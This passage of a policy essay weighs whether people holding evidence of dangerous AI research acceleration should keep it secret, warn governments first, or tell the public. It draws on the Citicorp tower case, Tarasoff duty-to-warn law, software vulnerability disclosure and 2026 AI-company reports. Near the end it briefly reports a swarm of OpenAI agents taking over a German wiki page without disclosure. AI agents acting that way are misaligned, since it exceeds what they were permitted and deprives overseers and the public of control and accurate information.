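In *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an anonymous case with almost identical facts. It commended the engineer for reporting the flaw to his client and designing a repair, but ruled that both he and the city engineer had acted unethically by keeping the secret. The board accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim, but not that it justified leaving thousands of people uninformed for months. It said the engineer should have told the client that he would go to the appropriate authorities unless the client promptly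 made and carried out a plan to inform those people. The board thought a carefully prepared announcement could have protected them without causing panic. Its criticism of the false reassurance seems right to me, but it had no way to test whether such an announcement would have avoided panic.

Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* (2025) draws on Morgenstern's interview notes and LeMessurier's file on the crisis. According to ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, the book makes LeMessurier look less heroic, partly because it shows him helping to hide the nature of the repairs. Greenburg still finds that almost everyone commended LeMessurier for coming forward.

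### Was the tower really in danger?

Later research suggests that LeMessurier overestimated the threat from diagonal winds. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) modelled a similar tower using modern wind-tunnel data. In the model, diagonal winds put about 20% to 30% less stress on the main columns and braces than head-on winds did. The model left out the sloping roof and neighbouring buildings, and the researchers lacked a full set of the Citicorp Center's blueprints.

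In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh then looked at results from the original wind-tunnel tests and suggested that the error came from LeMessurier treating a diagonal wind as two head-on winds that reached full strength at the same moment. The forces on the two sides actually fluctuate and don't peak together. Computers in 1978 could not track those fluctuations through every part of the tower, so Duthinh considers the decision to repair understandable.

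In *Blown Away*, an article for NIST, the US government's standards institute, Duthinh concludes that the braces did not need strengthening if the tower was safely designed for head-on winds. But by Vardaro's account, the office's mistake about the building's weight had left the joints with too few bolts for wind from any direction. The reanalysis therefore suggests that the danger was smaller, though it does not show that the tower was safe.

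If the danger was exaggerated, the case for quiet repair is stronger. The repair cost a few million dollars, whereas a public warning might have emptied part of Manhattan needlessly. But secrecy also delayed the discovery of the error. LeMessurier released neither his internal report nor the wind-tunnel results, as Engineers Ireland notes, so outsiders could not check his conclusion for decades.

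### Would quiet repair work for AI?

To the extent that silence at Citicorp was defensible, it was because five conditions held. The engineers knew how to fix the flaw, the repair was short, the owner was willing to pay for it, officials knew about the danger, and the public had a fallback if the repair came too late. Evidence that AI research was speeding up dangerously would probably meet only one of these conditions, and only partly.

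AI acceleration has no known fix comparable to welding plates over bolts. A developer could stop using its best models for research or limit their computing power, but its rivals could carry on. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) points out that a carmaker issuing a recall can generally identify a faulty part and replace it, while an AI system can behave differently depending on its instructions and surroundings.

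The risk of waiting would also grow during an intelligence explosion, whereas at the Citicorp Center it shrank as the welders worked. LeMessurier estimated the chance of a storm that would topple the tower at about one in 16 per year, so the chance during the repairs was at most that.

Citicorp had good reason to pay for the repair, since it cost a small fraction of the $175 million tower and a collapse would have ruined the bank's reputation. An AI developer that slowed down, by contrast, might lose its lead to a competitor, while much of the danger it averted would have fallen on other people. It might agree to slow down if its rivals had to do the same, but someone who holds the evidence cannot arrange that by speaking to one company in private.

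Informing officials is the easiest condition for a holder to meet, and it is the first step in proposals to warn governments before the public. But as with bank supervisors, informing them helps only if they can act. New York's officials could certify welders, inspect their work and clear the streets.

The fallback is the hardest part to reproduce. New York could keep its evacuation plan secret because residents only had to leave when the police told them to. People cannot evacuate from an intelligence explosion, and preparing for one might mean passing new laws, strengthening computer security across whole industries and negotiating with other countries. The people responsible for this work could not start until someone told them why it was needed.

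## Breaking confidence to protect others: the Tarasoff rule

Several professions promise secrecy but make an exception when silence would leave someone else in serious danger. The best-known exception comes from psychotherapy. In 1976, California's highest court ruled that a therapist who believes a patient is likely to attack somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that requires revealing the patient's confidences. Bank supervisors and the Citicorp engineers kept quiet because they thought silence would be better for the people at risk, whereas the court's reasoning applies where silence mainly benefits the person who asked for it. On this view, even a developer's legitimate interest in secrecy can count for less than other people's lives.

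### The murder of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided to have Poddar committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and stopped any further attempt to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

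This is her parents' account, which the Supreme Court of California took as true in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) to decide whether they had a case. American law does not ordinarily require anyone to warn a stranger about what a third person might do. Courts make an exception for someone with a "special relationship" to either the dangerous person or the victim. Before *Tarasoff*, they had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. The court decided that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her.

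The duty begins when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, or calling the police. Moore had called the police, but the court said he might have had to do more once he knew that Poddar was free again. The court let the parents sue both Moore and the superior who had overruled him for failing to warn.

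Professional bodies including the American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because others might save lives. Justice Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but the majority also told therapists to break a confidence only when they had to, and as discreetly as the danger allowed.

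Justice Clark, dissenting, predicted that the ruling would lead to more violence. He argued that people who feared exposure would avoid treatment, that those who came would hide their violent thoughts, and that a patient whose therapist had informed on him would lose the trust that makes therapy work. Therapists would also protect themselves from lawsuits by giving too many warnings or locking up harmless people. Justice Mosk agreed with the result but would have held therapists responsible only if they had actually predicted violence, because he doubted that the profession had a reliable standard for judging when a therapist should have predicted it.

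### Which victims count

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California limited its *Tarasoff* rule to victims who could be identified in advance. The county had sent a juvenile offender home to his mother on temporary leave, although it knew he had threatened to kill a young child in the neighbourhood. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The county had not warned the mother, the police or the neighbours. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn them, because the offender had not threatened any particular child.

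The majority's reasons were mostly practical. If officials warned the public about every such release, people would hear so many warnings that they would stop listening. Telling the police would achieve little because they had no duty to act. The court also quoted an example of how even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test tells killers from other people with 95% accuracy. Among 100,000 people, it would identify 95 of the 100 killers but also flag 4,995 harmless people, so fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would be a killer.

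Tobriner, who had written the Tarasoff opinion, dissented. He thought the lack of a named victim should affect only which precautions were reasonable. Even if the county could not usefully warn a whole neighbourhood, it could have told the mother, who might have watched her son more closely.

In 1985, California's legislature further protected therapists by making them immune from lawsuits over a patient's violence unless the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Even then, under *AB 733* (2006), a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is not liable. A separate law requires therapists to report such threats to the police within 24 hours, according to *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, a guide from CAMFT, a California therapists' association.

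Washington State's Supreme Court went the other way in 2016, in *Volk v. DeMeerleer*. A man had killed his former fiancée and one of her sons, tried to kill another son, and then killed himself. Over nine years of treatment, he had told his psychiatrist of suicidal and homicidal thoughts but had never named the family as targets. The court held that the psychiatrist owed reasonable care to all foreseeable victims, and left a jury to decide whether these victims were foreseeable. In *Volk decision*, Hanscom (2018) objected on behalf of the state's doctors that replacing "reasonably identifiable" with "foreseeable" greatly enlarged their responsibilities.

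Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, counted eleven states that let therapists decide whether to warn, while Virginia had rejected the duty outright. The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt, similarly allow a lawyer to reveal a client's secret to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The official commentary gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities, even though nobody knows which residents will fall ill or when.

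On paper, engineers have a stricter obligation. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement and this endangers life or property.

### Did the duty to warn save lives?

States adopted these laws at different times, which makes it possible to test Clark's prediction. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. According to an earlier version of the study in his dissertation, he took yearly homicide rates from death certificates for 1981 to 2003 and compared each state with itself before and after its law changed. He controlled for national trends and for differences in factors such as unemployment, police spending and drug use. He found no similar effect on car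 theft or robbery, which suggests that the laws did not simply coincide with a general rise in crime.

Surveys of therapists suggest that the laws might have done harm by making patients less open. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% said patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists had a motive to exaggerate the damage, because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

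Edwards's estimate is also uncertain. About half the states had passed some version of the rule by 1986, as crack cocaine was spreading through American cities, and he admits that good measures of crack use are scarce. He also cannot tell whether patients concealed their thoughts or therapists turned dangerous patients away. The effect is surprisingly large, too. Edwards cites a finding that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in Britain. If the American figure is similar, killings by such people would have had to rise by half to raise the total by 5%, unless the laws also kept many dangerous people out of treatment. The study is a reason to take Clark's warning seriously, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the duty did.

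AI developers might react as Clark expected patients to, by showing evaluators less. Governments face a similar temptation when reporting disease outbreaks. But a developer that needs an outside evaluation to satisfy customers or regulators would have less freedom to withhold information than a patient, who can skip therapy.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The nearest case in AI so far involves a user's secrets rather than a developer's. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. The company decided against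 it because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the company's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to Wall Street Journal coverage cited in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. Lawsuits filed since then allege that the company's global affairs team blocked a report, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued in September, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. If that is true, the staff were in much the same position as Moore when Powelson stopped him.

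No court has yet ruled on these claims. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court had applied this duty to an AI company. In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits, arguing in part that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

OpenAI did change its threshold. O'Leary wrote that the company might now refer a user to the police even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have reported the killer's banned account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, since the killer had opened a second account that OpenAI found only after her name became public. The company did not answer when Global News asked exactly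 when it had loosened the criteria. British Columbia wants the law to go further and has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Geist would rather make companies be more open about their policies than have them report more users to the police.

The old threshold failed in this case partly because it required the danger to be imminent, and the attack came eight months later. But outsiders do not know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned whose owners never hurt anyone. With hundreds of millions of users, even an accurate test would flag many harmless people, as in the illustration the Thompson court quoted.

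### Does acceleration evidence fit the rule?

An intelligence explosion could be far more dangerous than any single patient, for instance if it produced systems that nobody could control. But the evidence of danger would be less direct. Poddar said he would kill someone, whereas data showing that AI research has doubled in speed contain no threat. A holder would have to argue both that the acceleration was likely to continue and that it was likely to lead to serious harm. Showing that it was likely to continue would not be enough, since METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models low even though they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

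The field also has no settled standards for judging such evidence, so it would be hard to say what a competent holder should have concluded. Mosk's narrower rule therefore suits AI better than the majority's. Under his rule, a holder would be at fault for recognising the danger and keeping quiet, but not for misreading the data.

Requiring harm to be imminent could make a warning useless. A therapist can wait until an attack seems near because warning the victim takes one phone call. Governments would need far longer to respond. If they needed six months and an intelligence explosion might begin in three, the warning would already be late. A better test is whether waiting for more certainty would use up the time needed to respond.

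The danger would be to everyone, so there are no identifiable victims. Under Thompson, that would probably rule out a legal duty, but the court's practical reasons only partly apply. California releases thousands of offenders a year, while only a few holders have acceleration evidence, so their warnings would not necessarily be so frequent that people ignored them. The lawyers' rule on poisoned water also shows that a profession can allow disclosure to protect people who cannot be identified.

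The court's other worry, that the people warned might do nothing, is more serious for AI. Tarasoff could have stayed away from Poddar if someone had told her about his threat. An ordinary citizen who learned that AI research was accelerating could do little alone, so a warning would have to reach people who could restrict the research or prepare for its effects. Telling them once might not be enough, since the police let Poddar go even after Moore warned them.

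An outside evaluator would also have trouble showing the required special relationship. It neither treats nor controls the developer, so an American court might well find that it owed the public no duty. The moral argument doesn't depend on that relationship, because it rests on the evaluator knowing about a danger that the people at risk cannot discover themselves.

A rule adapted to acceleration might let a holder break a confidence if it has good grounds to believe that AI progress poses a substantial risk of death or comparable harm to many people, that further delay would leave too little time to respond, and that the developer will not deal with the danger on its own. Under this rule, the holder should tell those best able to reduce the risk, reveal only what they need to know, and go to others if they don't act.

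This is a permission because a duty backed by lawsuits would push holders to report every ambiguous result, much as Clark feared therapists would. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access might never use the permission. California's treatment of therapists suggests that protecting holders from lawsuits if they take their evidence to specified officials would partly solve this problem. Whistleblower statutes already give some employees similar protection.

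## Telling governments first and the public later

A holder who has decided to break a confidence still has to choose whom to tell, in what order, and how much to disclose. In a tiered warning, the holder tells the developer first, then governments, then the public, and gives each audience only the evidence it needs.

Only a few people could do much about an intelligence explosion at short notice, and a holder can warn them without telling everyone else. Officials can study a company's compute figures without publishing them, which would help its rivals. They can also check the holder's analysis, so a mistake might be caught before it causes a public scare. If the danger is real, they can prepare a response before the news gets out, as the British authorities failed to do with Northern Rock. Telling only officials also breaks less of the holder's promise of confidentiality, so the developer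 may be more willing to keep sharing data.

### How security researchers disclose software flaws

Software security routinely uses tiered warnings, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once users can install it. Criminals could exploit the flaw before it was fixed if she published at once, but the maker might never fix it if she promised to wait as long as the maker liked.

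Researchers therefore set deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it, and then publishes even if there is no patch. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, but no technical details. The deadline works because the researcher is free to publish. It would put less pressure on an AI developer who knows that a non-disclosure agreement bars the holder from publishing.

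### From software to AI

Two papers from 2024 adapted this approach to AI. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a clearing house for reports that an AI model could do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Developers and others who found such an ability would send their evidence to the clearing house, which would pass the important reports to those able to respond.

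*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving governments the most information, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, safety incidents and safeguards, but no commercially sensitive information about how a company builds its models. A developer would get these reports only if it contributed its own.

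Acceleration evidence doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A sudden rise in research speed is arguably a dangerous capability, which the scheme would share with rivals, but the proof is in compute and training records, which only governments would see. Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. They also say that a government recipient needs the security to keep a secret, the expertise to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They think governments would have to develop this combination over time.

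When they wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several later laws name officials who must receive certain reports, but some of the oversight that has since developed in Washington is informal and secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

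### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally because it was so good at hacking. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first. This gave them a head start of about two months. On 9 June, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

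Anthropic restricted access to the model more than news of it, since anyone could read in April what the model could do. Outsiders could therefore examine the claim. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI later took a similar course with its Astra model and at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

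Anthropic also published two discoveries it made with Mythos Preview that summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication gave criminals little to exploit and warned people about HAWK before they relied on it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses reported to the NSA

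Other discoveries concerned cryptography that people use every day, much of which relies on mathematical problems that should take an attacker impossibly long to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

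VandeHei reports that these conversations began in the summer, when the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, approached the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. They said they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei was unsure whether all three companies complied. Anonymous sources told Reuters that they had, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. According to the story, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had practically stopped in November.

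The joint statement does not mention a pause. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which would be an odd choice if both companies had agreed to slow down.

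The public learned of the evidence on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). This encryption, also called post-quantum cryptography, uses different mathematics from the encryption it replaces. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other companies backed the government's call within hours, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto). British and Australian agencies also urged a faster move, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs,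 2026).

Telling governments first worked in some ways. Officials had time to write guidance, so people got the bad news and advice on what to do at the same time. VandeHei says the NSA went public sooner than even the companies had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

But the warning was too vague for outsiders to judge. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts piecing the story together from hints because the agencies had not named the affected algorithms. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume the two main kinds of web encryption were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and could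 lose access to further information if they spoke. He fears that organisations will now rush their upgrades and cause outages. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Within a day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

### What each audience could do

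The developer's board can order the company to move computing power away from AI research, and a holder can usually tell the board about the evidence without breaking any promise. The board can already obtain the data, so it mainly needs an honest interpretation of them. But it may have a financial interest in the conclusion. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of a dangerous acceleration could disrupt such a sale. A board might respond by commissioning a more favorable analysis or ending the evaluator's access. The holder should therefore tell the board first but not wait long for its answer.

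A technical regulator or government testing institute can check whether the holder has misread the data, but it needs the underlying records and ideally the same figures from other developers, which a single evaluator may never see. Its staff could later join an AI company and take a rival's figures with them. An institute that only tests models may be unable to stop a developer, and it may have little expertise. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models for dangers.

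National security officials may get results fastest. The NSA reportedly got three competing companies to pause a line of research just by asking. These officials need to know how fast AI is improving, how sure the holder is, and whether a foreign government could steal the models or the methods behind them. They are also the most able to silence the holder, because they can classify the information they give the holder. Before accepting any secret information from them, the holder should settle what it may still tell others.

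Allied governments can protect their own networks and press the first government to act. To do either, they need the conclusion and enough evidence to check it themselves. In the cryptography case, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The centre's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was valid but would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. An ally that heard directly from the holder would be freer to speak. But every extra government adds people who could leak the news or pass it to their country's AI companies.

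A rival government could slow its own developers if it believed that everyone was in danger and that its competitors would slow down too. It would need evidence of the danger and a way to check that the others were slowing down, but it wouldn't need any training methods. But it might instead treat the evidence as a reason to speed up, or as a guide to what was worth stealing. A private holder who approached such a government alone could face prosecution, so governments should handle these contacts themselves, perhaps through an international body, much as nuclear inspectors refer cases to the United Nations Security Council.

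Other developers can say whether they see the same acceleration, and could agree to slow down together if competition law allowed it. They need to know how large the effect is and which safeguards are failing. Once told, they might also race to catch up, though that was less of a worry in the cryptography case because Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses before their joint announcement.

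The public can press politicians to act, and researchers and journalists might notice if officials were doing nothing. The public needs to know the conclusion and how confident the holder is in it, and needs some advice on what to do. A warning may make people overreact or panic, but it can state an alarming conclusion without giving away dangerous details. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* covers a similar joint warning that June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

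### Would officials sit on the evidence?

A government that is warned first may prefer to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a hidden weakness can be worth more to it than a repaired one. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses that the companies reported, a question nobody without access to classified information can answer. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal flaws it finds. Soghoian considers this process tilted towards secrecy and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

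The US government has hoarded security information before. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the hacking tool built on it. Hackers then used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

The temptation could be stronger with acceleration. If a government learned that one of its own companies was pulling ahead, it might see a military advantage and urge the company on. It might also try to control who else found out. The Jerusalem Post's sources say the NSA is considering rules that would let it see significant AI-backed code-breaking findings first and require security clearances for sensitive work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defends the government's right to decide who sees what and when, arguing that encryption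 is something of a special case. If officials claimed the same right over acceleration evidence, a holder could lose the ability to warn anyone else.

Defenders of tiered warnings can reply that deadlines and multiple recipients limit this danger. Officials gain little by stalling if the holder tells them in advance when it will go to the next audience, and if several bodies have the evidence, none can bury it without the others noticing. But in the cryptography case two agencies and at least two companies knew, and the secret still held for months. The NSA and CAISI answer to the same president, and the British agency deferred to the NSA. The companies say they consulted the government on timing, but they mention no date on which they would have published regardless. A second recipient is a better check if it has different interests from the first, as senior legislators from an opposing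 party would. Britain similarly requires the chancellor to brief two committee chairs about secret bank loans.

To their credit, the officials did go public, and sooner than the companies expected. But the government's own networks needed the new encryption, so it had a selfish reason to get everyone to switch. It might have no such reason to reveal that an American company's AI research was accelerating out of control.

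### Acceleration has no patch

Software flaws can eventually be published, because the details do much less harm after most users have installed the patch. The cryptographic weaknesses also have a remedy, the post-quantum standards, though installing them everywhere will take time. An acceleration in AI research has no such remedy, so a holder who waited until publication was safe might never publish.

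The public disclosure date therefore has to be a fixed time after the first report, whatever the recipients do. There is also too little time to tell the audiences one by one. If each of the six audiences before the public had two weeks, the public would hear after 12 weeks, longer than METR took to publish its pilot report. A holder could instead tell the board on the first day, the regulator and security officials that same week, and legislators and an allied government the week after. The public could then hear within a month.

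The holder could also split the evidence, sharing training methods and compute records only with governments and publishing the conclusion much sooner, as Project Zero does with its early notices. A short statement might give the estimated pace of progress, the holder's confidence in that estimate, and the names of the bodies that have seen the data. Rivals would learn little about how to match that pace, and journalists would know which officials to question about their response.

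## Telling the public early

A tiered warning reaches the people at risk last, and advocates of early publicity would tell them much sooner. People who could lose their livelihoods or their lives in an intelligence explosion have a claim to know while they can still influence what happens. Governments may move too slowly, or want the technology so badly that they ignore the danger, and public pressure may then be the only thing that changes their minds. Secrets about AI companies also tend to come out, so a holder who stays quiet may be letting someone else decide when the public hears and how accurate the first account is.

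### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, but all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. It said employees were among the few who could hold the companies to account, yet their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company. It added that whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

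The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not use non-disparagement agreements, or threats to an employee's shares, to stop criticism about risk. It would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would also let them raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risk after other processes had failed.

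Under the letter's proposal, employees should be free to take confidential information to the public until an adequate anonymous channel exists. Once it does, they should try it first. In either case, they should reveal no more than necessary. The proposal therefore follows much of the logic of a tiered warning, but a company that wants its staff to wait has to build the channel first.

*My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* explains how one signatory, Saunders, understood these principles. In his example, an employee reports a concern, hears nothing within the 30 days that company policy allows for a reply, and then talks to a reporter. He also distinguishes trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from the much larger amount of information that companies call confidential. For acceleration evidence, a company's training methods would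 be trade secrets, while the pace of its research would only be confidential. Saunders would also like the independent organisation to be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought a company was behaving irresponsibly.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Congress was slower to take up the letter's complaint about whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, and in August 2026 its supporters were still trying to get it passed.

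### What the companies published in 2026

The letter argued for the freedom to warn and contained no data. Two years later, the companies themselves published detailed figures on how AI was changing their research.

Anthropic went first, publishing *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. The paper reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It also described a test of research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestions with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion from April's best model 64% of the time, compared with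 51% for the best model of the previous November. In 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic said it published because public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, co-founder Jack Clark said the best approach was to "give people a sense of what's coming" and that he wanted lawmakers to understand the subject early. Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It did not estimate how much its research had sped up overall, and it acknowledged that counting lines of code almost certainly exaggerated the gain.

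OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) makes the democratic argument most directly. OpenAI wrote that people everywhere should have "a meaningful voice" in how AI develops, which requires knowing how AI is driving research inside the companies. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running AI agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once.

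OpenAI also revealed the effect of restricting work on its new Astra model, which it did on 7 August because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI examined, but researchers moved enough work to other models to make up for about 85% of the drop. An outsider who knew only that OpenAI had restricted its strongest model might have thought that its research had slowed sharply.

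OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. It would still withhold some security and proprietary information, and it gave no overall estimate of its research speed.

Its chief scientist published a more personal warning, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), on the same day. He wrote that "internal results" made him strongly expect that progress could continue at this speed until AI was improving itself. He thought nobody was prepared for the consequences, and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and that governments would make international coordination a top priority. But he did not publish the internal results, so readers had to take his word for what they implied.

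The press coverage shows how easily such figures can change in the retelling. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its researchers worked. OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all night without achieving anything. A holder who warns the public should therefore explain plainly both what a number means and what it does not mean.

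Kahn also reports that, a few days before these posts, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, adds that Pachocki had recently rushed to correct misunderstandings after a leak about changes to the design of OpenAI's models. Both cases suggest that secrets come out, but outsiders never hear of the secrets that companies keep. And the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the American government stayed secret for months.

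### Warnings from individuals

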